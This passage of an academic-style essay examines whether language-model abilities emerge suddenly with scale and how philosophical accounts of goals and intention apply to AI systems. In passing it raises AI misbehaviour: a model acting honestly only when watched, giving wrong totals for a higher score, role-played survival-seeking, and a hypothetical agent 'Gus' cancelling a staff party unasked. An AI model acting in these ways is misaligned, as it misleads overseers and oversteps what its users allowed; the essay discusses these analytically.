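Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this in 2022, when they warned that exact match can hide gradual progress. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss was already improving in models whose scores were still close to chance. But they argued that partial credit couldn't be the whole explanation, since some of the jumps were on multiple-choice tests, which have no partly correct answers. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that argument on the tasks where they used the Brier score, but Berti and colleagues point out that they used it on only three.

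Berti and colleagues also argue that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to mark arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724 and a model writes 2724, it has only one digit wrong but is out by 7,000. They add that some of the smoothness in the second GPT-3 experiment comes from plotting accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. And on a few tasks, such as modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, scores jump even with partial credit.

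The right scoring method depends on what one wants to know. An accountant has no use for a sum with only four of its five digits right, so for an accountant the jump in exact-match scores is real. Someone who wants to forecast the next model's abilities should prefer the smoother measure, because it reveals progress that exact match hides. Schaeffer and colleagues undermined the inference that a jump in scores reflects a sudden change in the network.

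Schaeffer went further, telling Stanford HAI that there was no evidence "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments don't test that claim, because emergence as complexity scientists define it doesn't require a sudden jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

### Many runs of the same model

A scaling curve usually has one model at each size, because training a large model is expensive. But the result of training can depend on the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained very small models hundreds of times to investigate how much the seed matters.

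In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each network size. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one of networks that had learned a method that carried over to longer numbers and one of networks that had not, with few in between. The share of successful runs rose gradually with network size.

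As a made-up example of how this creates a jump, suppose that a successful run scores 90%, a failed run scores zero, and the share of successful runs at three model sizes is 30%, 45% and 60%. The average score rises steadily, from 27% to about 40% to 54%. But the most common result at each size is 0%, 0% and 90%. Researchers who train one model at each size will most likely see something like this jump and report a breakthrough. With different seeds, they could have found one at a smaller or larger size.

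To check whether the scoring method had produced the two clusters, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The two clusters still appeared with this measure.

They couldn't afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took two small ones from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and gave each a fresh random start in its final layers. They then continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects. They did this 80 times for each mixture. For the model with half a billion parameters:

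- With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs scored near zero.
- With 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more, which is what guessing among four options would give.
- With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around the guessing level or above it.

The model with 1.5 billion parameters had no failed cluster at 10%. Here too, the clusters persisted under a continuous measure. The loss on the training text, however, formed a single smooth hump.

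The Qwen result is a less impressive example of a new ability than the addition result. A model that scores near zero on a four-option test does worse than random guessing because it isn't giving valid answers. Much of the gap between the clusters therefore comes from whether the models had learned to answer in the right format. Restarting the final layers is also only a substitute for training from scratch.

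Still, this work challenges Schaeffer and colleagues by showing that some jumps are real, because an individual network either has the method or lacks it. It also challenges Wei and colleagues, since the size at which a jump appears on a published curve may be partly luck. Zhao and colleagues did find one sudden change that didn't depend on the luck of a single run. No network with fewer than three layers learned to add longer numbers, but some with three layers did. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above that minimum.

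### Thousands of different models

Sun and Wang (2025), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, compared existing models using results from a public leaderboard, which covered 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted flexible curves to the scores as a function of model size. None of the twelve tests had a sharp transition. Scores rose and fell in waves as size increased, and beyond a certain size (about 7 billion parameters on the easier tests and 84 billion on the harder ones) further gains became unpredictable.

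The leaderboard results are good evidence against a universal size at which models acquire an ability, but weaker evidence against jumps within a family. GPT-3 models began to do arithmetic at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA models at 68 billion. If hundreds of families each jumped at a different size, their average would rise gradually. The leaderboard also mixes models with very different training data, so a model's size is a poor guide to how much it has learned.

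### Loss instead of size

A model's loss might be a better guide to its abilities than its size. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested them on twelve sets of questions, and tested the three main models repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size, so a small model trained on a lot of text could do as well as a larger one trained on less.

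On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and a set of mathematics word problems in English and Chinese), the models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. Du and colleagues rescored the two exams using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and both measures also began to improve markedly at that threshold. They therefore proposed a new definition, under which an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it.

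This partly supports the original claim, because a forecaster who had seen only models with a loss above 2.2 would have had no sign of progress on these exams. But once scores start to rise, they rise gradually rather than jumping. The 2.2 figure is also specific to this experiment, since a different text collection or way of dividing text into tokens would give different losses.

Loss can also be misleading. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which Elhady and colleagues continued training Llama 2, a mainly English model, in Basque. One version was trained only on Basque, and the other on Basque and some English. The two became almost equally good at predicting Basque text. On multiple-choice tests, however, the version trained on some English jumped by eight percentage points within 2,000 training steps, while the other never made a similar jump. Training on Basque alone had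 damaged the model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and the loss did not reflect this.

### Why a skill might wait for a threshold

Several ordinary explanations could account for a delay followed by rapid progress. For example, Wei and colleagues suggest that a problem requiring a certain number of sequential steps may need a network with at least about that many layers.

Another explanation is that different parts of the training data compete for the network's limited capacity. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into a large amount of web text. When the biographies were too small a share of the mixture, the network learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Above a certain share, or a certain model size, it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues explain this by modelling the network as a learner that uses its limited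 capacity wherever it reduces the loss most. A small network uses all of its capacity on web text as long as that reduces the loss more than learning the biographies would. A slightly larger network has capacity left over for the biographies. The transition appears in the loss on the biographies, so a harsh scoring method did not create it.

An average score can also stay flat while scores on easy and hard questions move in opposite directions. Wu and Lo (2024) sorted exam questions by difficulty and found that, as models grew, scores on hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on easy questions rose, dipped and rose again. The average barely moved while these changes cancelled out, then rose sharply when both groups were rising.

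### Learning from the prompt

Lu and colleagues (2023) proposed that the many abilities reported as emergent are really one, *in-context learning*, which is a model's use of examples in its prompt to work out what to do, without any change to its weights. Most of the reported abilities came from few-shot tests, which supply such examples. According to Berti and colleagues, Lu and colleagues tested four model families on 22 tasks without the examples, and the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two. One exception tested knowledge of Hinduism, which depends on memory, and the other tested the grammar of nonsense words.

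If this is right, a large model may have become better at following examples, which helps it unscramble words, add numbers and answer riddles, rather than acquiring a separate ability for each. That would make the list of abilities less mysterious, but the growth of in-context learning would still need explaining. Lu and colleagues also concluded that training models to follow instructions does not give them real reasoning ability. They tested models from 2023 and earlier, and their conclusion now looks wrong because later models solve difficult mathematical problems without any worked examples in the prompt.

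### Induction heads and symbols

In-context learning is one of the few abilities for which researchers have identified part of the mechanism. Language models contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) describes induction heads, which complete repeated patterns. If a text mentions "Ana Okafor" and, a page later, "Ana" again, an induction head retrieves the word that followed the earlier "Ana" and makes "Okafor" more likely as the next word. This works even for names that never appeared in training, because the head relies on the repetition rather than the name.

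Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, and that over the same period models become much better at using earlier text to predict later text. When they removed the heads from small models, this ability declined. For large models, most of their evidence was that the two changes happen together.

Berti and colleagues describe a more abstract version, found by Yang and colleagues (2025). Suppose a prompt contains "cat dog cat" and "sun hat sun", and then "pen cup". The natural continuation is "pen", because each group has the form ABA. Yang and colleagues identified three sets of heads that together produce this answer. Heads in the early layers replace the words with something like the variables A and B, heads in the middle layers predict which variable comes next, and heads in the later layers turn that variable back into a word. A simple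 classifier could identify the variable from the network's internal activity more than 98% of the time, even for words it had never seen. The researchers also intervened on the heads, as well as observing them.

This arrangement appeared in three model families, at sizes from 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Four older GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, did badly on the task and lacked reliable versions of the first set of heads. The difference might be due to training data rather than size. In either case, the new ability came with a new internal organisation, which a test score alone could not have shown.

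### Grokking

Some of the clearest evidence about sudden learning comes from tiny networks. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) summarises work in which Power and colleagues trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, 60 + 50 is 13. Power's team trained the networks on the answers to some of the sums and tested them on the rest.

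At first the networks only memorised the sums they had seen, and did no better than chance on the others. If training continued for long enough, they suddenly began to get nearly all the unseen sums right as well. Power and colleagues called this delayed success *grokking*. It happens within a single network, with no change in size.

Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) later analysed a network that had learned to do modular addition. It treated each number as an angle and added numbers by combining rotations, like adding hours by turning a clock hand. The network developed this method gradually, while its score on unseen sums was still poor. The score rose sharply only later, as the network removed what it had memorised. The jump in the score was therefore real and reflected a real change of method, though that change was gradual.

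It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models. Du and colleagues point out that grokking happens after a network has fitted its training data too closely, whereas a large model has usually not finished fitting its data. They suggest that such a model may already have fitted some patterns, such as addition, while it is still learning the rest. Hong and Hong looked for a sudden change in a network with 3.6 million parameters that learned to write Shakespeare one letter at a time. They report a point at which fragments give way to proper words, with no sign of it in the loss. However, they designed their measures to find such a transition, and given Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments with image networks, a jump that appears only under specially chosen measures needs more support.

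### A board inside an Othello network

Some researchers use "emergent" for internal structure unrelated to a model's size. One example is the Othello network that Krakauer and colleagues hesitated to count as emergence. Li and colleagues (2023) trained it on sequences of legal moves in Othello, a game in which players capture discs by trapping them between their own. The network saw the moves only as the names of squares. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read information from a network's internal activity, to classify each square as empty, black or white, and the probes were usually right.

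A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also altered the network's internal activity until the probe's output showed a different board, for instance with one disc flipped. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The researchers concluded that it kept track of the game using a model of the board.

Other researchers later studied how the network worked out the state of the board and described its method as a "bag of heuristics". The network seemed to use many narrow rules, each covering a few squares and a few kinds of move, rather than one general procedure for flipping discs. This weakens the claim that the network found a compact description of the game, but it is compatible with the claim that the network represents the board, because a large enough set of rules can be right nearly all the time.

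### Why the argument moved from curves to mechanisms

By 2026, researchers had shown that one family of models can have a jump or a smooth slope depending on the scoring method, the random seed and the quantity on the horizontal axis. The 2026 version of the survey by Berti and colleagues therefore stops trying to settle the matter with curves. It argues that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence, and adopts the standard that Krakauer and colleagues had proposed. On that standard an ability is most convincingly emergent when a compact internal mechanism explains it. Berti and colleagues ask three things of a proposed mechanism:

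1. Does it track the ability, so that it is present when the ability is?
2. Does the behaviour change when researchers interfere with it?
3. Does it screen off the weights, so that knowing them adds nothing useful to the prediction?

Language models are knowledge-in systems, which means they take up structure from their surroundings. A model that has read most of the internet may do well on a test by blending many similar examples, and it would get the same score as a model that had the ability being tested.

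The first two questions have good answers for the symbol-handling heads. All three have good answers for the modular addition network, since the clock method predicts its outputs without reference to individual weights, but this network is only a toy model. The third question is harder to answer for the Othello network, because a long list of special rules is hardly a simpler description. For ordinary arithmetic there is partial evidence. Berti and colleagues report that Chen and colleagues (2024) found language models working through sums digit by digit, with intermediate results that appear around the tenth layer and become less reliable in longer sums. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed have not been examined in this way.

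Models can also have internal mechanisms that a search for sudden improvements would miss. Dong and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, found that a model's internal activity before it writes the first word of a response already carries information about the response's length and number of reasoning steps. They detected this information in models with only 1.5 billion parameters, and it was only slightly clearer in larger ones.

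### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues drew a further distinction in 2025, between emergent *capability* and emergent *intelligence*. A pocket calculator has many capabilities, but it can't notice that two of its methods are alike and adapt one of them to a new problem. A gifted mathematician, they wrote, is clearly not just a vast collection of calculators. They took intelligence to mean using a few compact ideas to solve a wide range of problems. Their example was the inverse square law, which physicists carried by analogy from gravity to electricity, sound and light. They called this doing "more with less". They thought language models at best did more with more, and saw little reason to expect them to be intelligent.

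New mathematics is a good test of part of this view. Suppose a model proves a conjecture that mathematicians have failed to prove for years, and the proof depends on a construction nobody has used before.

Such a proof would answer one of Krakauer and colleagues' objections, which was that nobody had ruled out memorised training data as the explanation for models' apparent abilities. A model can't memorise a proof that no text contains. The proof would also weaken their suggestion that models might be especially useful for problems that need brute force. A new construction is an idea that mathematicians can understand and use elsewhere, which is close to what they meant by doing more with less.

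Krakauer and colleagues also regard economy, including economy of energy, as essential to intelligence, but a correct proof doesn't show how much computation or how many failed attempts went into it. Nor does it show whether the network relied on a few general concepts or an enormous number of special ones. To find out, researchers would have to examine the network while it worked, as they did with the much simpler task of completing ABA. Calling the system intelligent on the strength of the proof alone would be reasonable, but it would mean judging intelligence by results, an approach Krakauer and colleagues rejected.

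The proof would also not be evidence that the model wanted to settle the conjecture, since a system could produce the same proof whether it had a lasting interest in the question or was responding to a request.

### What a jump in addition leaves open

When a model's score on three-digit addition rises from 8% to 80%, we learn that it can now usually add when a prompt contains a sum. The test doesn't show whether the model *pursues* correct sums, because the prompt supplies the task and the test ends when the model answers. To find that out, we would have to see what the model does when nobody has asked for a sum. It might correct a mistake in a user's budget without being told to, look for another method when its calculator fails, or give a wrong total if that earned a higher score. Neither a scaling curve for addition nor a complete account of the circuit that does the adding contains this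 information.

The Othello network is a useful case because it has something like a picture of the board as well as a skill, yet it shows no sign of having winning as a goal. One of its training sets consisted of random legal moves, so that set contained no examples of players trying to win. The network's picture of the board helps it predict which moves are legal, and that doesn't depend on whether a move is a winning or losing one.

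A test name like "truthfulness" makes it easier to confuse what a model can do with what it aims to do. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer wrongly. DeepMind's Gopher models did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version until they reached 280 billion parameters, when the score rose to more than 20 percentage points above chance. The largest model could therefore often pick out the true answer, but this doesn't mean it had become honest, since lying competently also requires knowing which answer is true.

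Researchers could plot tendencies in the same way, by measuring how often models of different sizes say false things in ordinary use. But an increase with size would not show that the models intended to deceive. Wei and colleagues mention that larger GPT-3 models were more likely than smaller ones to repeat common human falsehoods. That result could come from an intention to deceive or from better imitation of what people write.

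## What it takes to have a goal or an intention

Whether a model that repeats falsehoods intends to deceive anyone depends partly on what an intention is, and philosophers disagree about that. They also disagree about what can have a goal. Some would say that a thermostat has one, while others would say that only living things do.

Some theories are about goals in general, and others are about the beliefs, desires and intentions that people use to explain one another. Philosophers call these states *propositional attitudes*, because each is an attitude to a proposition, something that can be true or false. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, stresses that the attitude matters as much as the proposition. A researcher who finds that an AI system represents the outbreak of a war can't tell from that alone whether the system believes that war has broken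 out or has war as its goal.

### Feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to give purpose a place in physical science. They were most interested in behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which signals from the goal keep correcting the movement towards it. One example was a target-seeking torpedo. If the ship turns, the signal changes and the torpedo turns too. This removes the old puzzle of how an outcome that hasn't happened yet can affect what happens now, because the present gap between the torpedo and the ship steers the torpedo.

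The philosopher Richard Taylor objected in 1950 that people also look for things that don't exist. Alchemists searched for the philosopher's stone, and no signal ever reached them from it. A defender can answer that the signal needn't come from the goal. A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a setting, and the setting exists even if the room never gets that warm. But this answer relies on the setting, which is a simple internal representation of the goal.

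### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, identified purpose by the pattern of a system's behaviour, whatever mechanism produced it. Goal-directed behaviour has *persistence*, meaning that the system keeps heading for an outcome despite disturbances, and *plasticity*, meaning that it can get there from different starting points or by different routes. A glider in the Game of Life lacks persistence, because the slightest damage stops it. Nagel also required the disturbance and the response to be independent variables that only the system's organisation coordinates. A runner's body heat and sweating meet this requirement, because they could vary separately, and in some illnesses they do. The requirement excludes a marble in a bowl, which seems persistent and plastic because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere on the side, but whose position fixes the force that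 pushes it back.

An observer can apply this account without knowing what goes on inside a system, so it works for both animals and machines. But it only detects goals in systems that are good at reaching them. A beginner who loses every game to a grandmaster still wants to win, but an observer wouldn't see any steady progress towards victory. A weak AI model might likewise have a goal that it is too incompetent to pursue.

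### Selection

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that behaviour occurs for the sake of an outcome if it occurs *because* it tends to produce that outcome. He explained biological functions in the same way. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, so the noise is only a side effect.

This formula counts too many effects as functions. Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who notices poisonous gas leaking from a hose and passes out before he can mend it. The leak continues because it knocked him out, but knocking out scientists is not its function. Ruth Millikan's theory avoids the problem by requiring copying. Something's function is whatever its ancestors did that explains why they were copied. Most sperm never reach an egg, but fertilising one is still their function, because there would be no sperm now if earlier ones hadn't done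 it. Millikan can therefore explain how something can have a purpose it nearly always fails to achieve, which is difficult for Nagel.

The hardest case for Millikan's theory is Donald Davidson's Swampman. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of Davidson, which goes home and writes philosophy. On this theory, the copy has no purposes because it has no history of selection, even though it behaves just as Davidson would. The same would be true of a neural network whose random starting weights happened to equal those of a trained model. The two networks would respond identically to every prompt, but only the trained one would have functions.

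### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour can be reliably predicted by assuming that it does, and that there is no deeper fact about whether it *really* has them. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its next move from the physics of its circuits (the physical stance) or from its program (the design stance), but will do far better by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules (the intentional stance). Dennett's view is a form of interpretationism, which Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define as the view that a system has such attitudes if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well.

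In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett argued that desires can be real patterns in behaviour rather than convenient fictions. A pattern in some data is real if there is a more efficient description of the data than a list of every bit. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life are real in this sense, because "a glider heading for the corner" replaces a long list of cells. Desires are real if attributing them to a person gives a similarly compact description of that person's behaviour.

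Almost anything can look as if it has a goal, and McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. In their framework, an observer knows how a system would respond to any sequence of inputs. The observer imagines a world for the system and an event that counts as success there, and may attribute that goal to the system if no other behaviour would have a better chance of success. Every system passes this test for some choice of world and goal. For a stone, the observer can imagine a world in which success comes whatever the stone does, so no behaviour would do better than lying still. For a clockwork toy, the observer can choose the goal of making exactly the toy's movements.

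Dennett's standard of compression deals with these examples, since a goal of "making exactly these movements" takes as long to state as the movements themselves. It helps less in choosing between two good readings. McGregor and colleagues show that several combinations of goals and beliefs generally fit the same system, and they regard this as a strength of the approach. But a developer may want to know whether a model is honest or only acts honestly because it expects to be watched. If both readings predict its behaviour equally well in every situation, an interpretationist has to say that there is no fact about which is correct.

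### Reasons and plans

A woman who visits her rich uncle may be fond of him and may also want to be in his will. Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person acts for a reason only if the reason causes the action. He took a reason to consist of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. So even if both motives would make sense of the visit, there is a fact about which one caused it.

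Davidson raised the hardest objection to his own account. In his example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and knows that letting go would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused him to let go, but he didn't do it intentionally. For an action to be intentional, the desire and belief have to cause it in the right way, and Davidson despaired of spelling out what that way is.

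Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) distinguished intentions from desires. Someone can want both to go to a concert and to stay at home, but can't sensibly intend to do both. Once she intends to go, she stops weighing the options, works out how to get there and rejects plans that clash. Bratman also used this idea to distinguish what people intend from what they merely foresee. One pilot bombs a munitions factory knowing that children next door will die, while another sets out to kill the children to terrify the enemy. If the children leave, only the second pilot has to change his plan. Checking whether an AI agent would have to change its plan if the harm were no longer going to happen could likewise help distinguish intended harm from a side effect.

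One difficulty for Bratman's account of intention is that a foolish plan seems to justify itself, because deciding to do something stupid would create a reason to do it. His answer was to assess the general habit of sticking to plans instead of each plan separately. He didn't offer his account as a theory of goals in general, and it would be too demanding as one, because a cat can hunt a mouse without having long-term plans.

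### An outcome represented inside

On another account, a system has a goal if something inside it represents an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. A thermostat's setting is a minimal example, and Chalmers counts it as a goal in a generalised sense that doesn't require a mind.

Two principles help decide what an internal state represents. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it reliably accompanies, as activity in some nerve cells accompanies edges in the visual field. Under the use principle, it represents whatever it leads the system to act on. The use principle matters more for desires. Roughly, a system desires an outcome when its actions would bring that outcome about if its beliefs were true. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* similarly distinguishes the appearance of a goal from a mechanism that stores information about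 the goal and keeps it stable. It proposes testing for the mechanism by intervening on it.

This account suits AI research because engineers can record every number in a network, which nobody can do for a brain. Chalmers proposes a "thought logging" system that would list a model's attitudes as they arise. For a chess program, the log might contain the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain queen move gives an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move.

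Dennett's best-known objection to the view that a goal must be explicitly stored comes from chess. A programmer once said of a rival's program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was true and useful, but the program contained no such rule. The preference came from many parts working together, so it was emergent in the weak sense, and someone searching the program for a stored goal would not have found it.

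### Norms of its own

When a thermostat breaks, only the people in the room have a problem. A bacterium that stops finding food dies. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, think that agency depends on this difference. They set three conditions:

- *Individuality.* The system produces or maintains itself, and so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- *Normativity.* Its own continued existence determines what is good or bad for it.
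- *Interactional asymmetry.* The system itself is the source of its dealings with its environment.

A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes its membrane and chemical machinery, sugar keeps these going while poisons break them down, and the bacterium swims toward sugar and away from poisons. A hospital patient being washed by a nurse meets the first two conditions but not the third, because the washing is not his action.

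The account explains better than its rivals why success and failure should matter to the system itself. But people also pursue goals that damage their bodies, as hunger strikers do. Barandiaran and Almendros reply that human norms also come from a second self-maintaining system, the network of habits that makes up a person's identity. For example, a philosopher works hard to write a good paragraph because she sees herself as a philosopher. This is plausible, but if habits can ground norms, it is less obvious why the system must be alive.

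Definitions of autonomy also differ. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, require an agent's behaviour to be authentic, meaning that it reflects what that individual has experienced and learned. They deny that single-celled organisms are agents, because such organisms react the way others of their kind do. Barandiaran and Almendros, by contrast, treat the bacterium as a prime example of an agent.

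### Six test cases

The table applies these accounts to six systems. The chatbot answers a single question, while the AI agent works for a day with tools, notes and the results of its actions. The verdicts on autonomy follow Barandiaran and Almendros.

| Account | River | Thermostat | Bacterium | Chess program | Chatbot | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly | Yes |
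| Persistence and plasticity | No | Little plasticity | Yes | Yes | One answer can't show it | Yes, if it gets round obstacles |
| Selected function | No | Yes, by design | Yes, by evolution | Yes, by design | Yes, by training | Yes, by training |
| Intentional stance | No | Barely | Barely | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Belief and desire as causes | No | No | No | Doubtful | Disputed | Disputed |
| Commitment to a plan | No | No | No | Little | Little | Yes, if the plan governs later steps |
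| Represented outcome | No | Yes, the setting | Doubtful | Yes | Unknown | At least in its notes |
| Autonomy | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |

The river is a closer case than it looks, because it flows round rocks and reaches the sea by whatever route is open. But the slope of the ground fixes its course, just as the bowl fixes the marble's. The bacterium is listed as doubtful because its way of navigating needs a brief memory but no picture of a destination. It compares the current sugar level with the level a moment ago and changes direction less often when the level is rising.

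The bacterium does well on autonomy and badly on representation, and the chess program does the reverse. The accounts therefore can't be ranked on a single scale from easy to strict, so there is no single measure of how close a system is to having goals.

The same language model might run both a chatbot and an agent. The agent is the better candidate for having goals because it gets feedback, meets obstacles and keeps a plan, all of which depend on the software around the model. Without that software, a larger model would meet these conditions no better than a smaller one.

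### The case for desires in language models

Frankish (2024) observes in *What are large language models doing?* that if people produced the sentences that chatbots produce, we would assume they wanted to give cooperative replies. Users predict chatbots all the time by attributing such wants to them. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* contrasts this with hammers, which people understand well enough by knowing what they are for. People can predict whether a chatbot will help with a burglary much better from knowing that it tries to avoid harm than from knowing that it is for producing text.

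For an interpretationist, having desires consists in such success. *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, 2025) is an interpretationist guide to the question. There is also some evidence of stable preferences. A welfare assessment of Anthropic's Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), found that Claude consistently avoided tasks that could contribute to harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical ones across several kinds of experiment.

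A model may choose consistently without having desires. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* points out that people show they value something by working for it, which a model can't do in a test that only asks it to pick between two options. A model could choose poetry tasks over spreadsheet tasks every time and still put equal effort into both.

The evidence about effort and action is thinner than the evidence about representation. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet important conditions in most theories of representation, but they find only inconclusive evidence that models have stable dispositions to act. In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make a stronger claim about *language agents*, their term for AI agents with a memory and written plans. They argue that these agents can have beliefs and desires on a wide range of theories.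 The agents store their goals as English sentences, which affect what they do. Patrick Butlin replies in an abstract on PhilPeople that it isn't obvious that language agents are agents.

### Role play

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds accept that it is useful to talk about a model's desires, but they do not conclude that it has any. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), they describe a chatbot as playing a character. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person who has thought of an object must stick with it. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object, but if the user reruns its last reply, it may name a different one that also fits all the earlier answers. In Bratman's terms, the chatbot was never committed to an object. An agent that wrote "teapot" in its private notes and consulted them would be committed to one. They also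 warn that role play can do real harm, since an agent that plays a character fighting for survival may take the same steps as one that wants to survive.

Role play normally requires a player. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, give the example of two friends, Roberta and Callum, playing *Dungeons & Dragons*. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the Queen by treating her as someone who wants order at court, but he can do just as well by thinking about Roberta, who wants an enjoyable game and has ideas about how the Queen behaves. Thinking about Roberta also helps when the players break off to argue about the rules. The players' minds explain everything that adding minds for the Queen and the bard would explain, so the Queen doesn't have a mind of her own.

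Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character has no performer behind it with a separate mind. They cite evidence that, outside dialogue, models trained as assistants behave much like plain text predictors, without a coherent psychology. The character is then the only thing on the chatbot's side of the conversation whose behaviour is easier to predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. They conclude that the character plausibly has a mind, which emerges in the conversation and doesn't belong to the model.

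Two users who disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request can find out who was right, which is a reason to doubt that the chatbot's character exists only in the user's imagination. Keeling and Street contrast this with the film *Cast Away*, in which a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball called Wilson. If his brother joined him and each separately guessed what Wilson would do next, they would have no reason to agree, because the ball never does anything to prove them wrong.

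That is a good answer to the comparison with Wilson. The larger conclusion depends on interpretationism, which Keeling and Street assume for the sake of argument. It also depends on psychological descriptions predicting better than simpler ones, which they argue for but don't measure. They allow exceptions, such as when a user types "You are a pirate" and the model produces pirate clichés. The instruction and the model's training explain that result without appealing to a pirate's desires.

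### Two denials

Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail their conditions for agency. People and machines maintain a model from outside, so it lacks individuality. Its training objective is also external, so it has no norms of its own. It partly meets the condition of interactional asymmetry when software lets it prompt itself, but someone still has to start it. Barandiaran and Almendros describe ChatGPT as a "library-that-talks", whose output has the structure of purposeful writing because the people who wrote its training text had purposes.

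They concede that language models easily count as agents on the computational view of the mind, which defines mental states by how they process information. The dispute is therefore mostly about which theory to accept. Their claim that models never notice their own mistakes unless prompted is also out of date, because an agent that completes a week's work has to catch many of its errors.

Barandiaran and Almendros compare the way a model relies on text with the way Leonard, the hero of the film *Memento*, relies on notes and photographs because he can't form new memories. This comparison is also awkward for them, because Leonard plainly has a goal, which is to find his wife's killer. They could answer that Leonard is a living man with something at stake, but then their argument depends on the model not being alive rather than on its lack of memory.

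*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who makes commitments, is guided by reasons and recognises its actions as its own. According to the paper, a language model doesn't meet these requirements because it only maps inputs to probabilities, and drawing a word at random from those probabilities is not a choice.

The paper is right that random sampling isn't choice. Developers can switch it off so that the model always takes the most likely word, and nobody would think this had removed the model's free will. But if a model makes choices, they would lie in the calculation that makes one word more likely than another, and the point about sampling doesn't rule that out. Compatibilists, who think that free choice can exist in a deterministic world, would ask whether the system responds to reasons. The paper considers and rejects this reply. Even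 if its conclusion is correct, responsibility requires more than having a goal, since cats have goals but people don't hold them morally responsible for what they do.

### Whose goal is it?

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that plays a miserly accountant called Gus. A user asks Gus to reduce her firm's spending. Gus finds a cheaper electricity contract and then cancels the staff Christmas party without asking. The cancellation might serve the goal of the developer, who rewarded savings in training, or of the user, whose instruction Gus took too literally. It might also reflect Gus's miserliness, or a tendency the model would show whatever character it played.

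Changing one thing at a time would help separate these explanations. If a generous character with the same instructions doesn't cancel the party, the miserliness belonged to Gus. If every character cancels parties, even when users ask for something else, the model is a more likely source. That result would also be a problem for Keeling and Street's view, because it would suggest that a player exists behind the characters after all.

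A goal can have more than one owner. An insurance salesman may want to sell a policy because his employer wants him to, and the sale is then a goal of both. Likewise, an agent could take on its user's goal as its own, and the user would still have it.

It is also hard to say what "the model" refers to. Jonathan Birch argues that a chatbot's apparent persistence is an illusion, because different data centres may process successive replies in one conversation. Keeling and Street respond by comparing a chatbot's character to the Dread Pirate Roberts of *The Princess Bride*, a role that several men fill in turn. The pirate persists as a character if each man continues the plans and grudges of the last. They think a chatbot's character can persist in the same way through the record of the conversation, although a sudden "jailbreak" may replace it with a new one.

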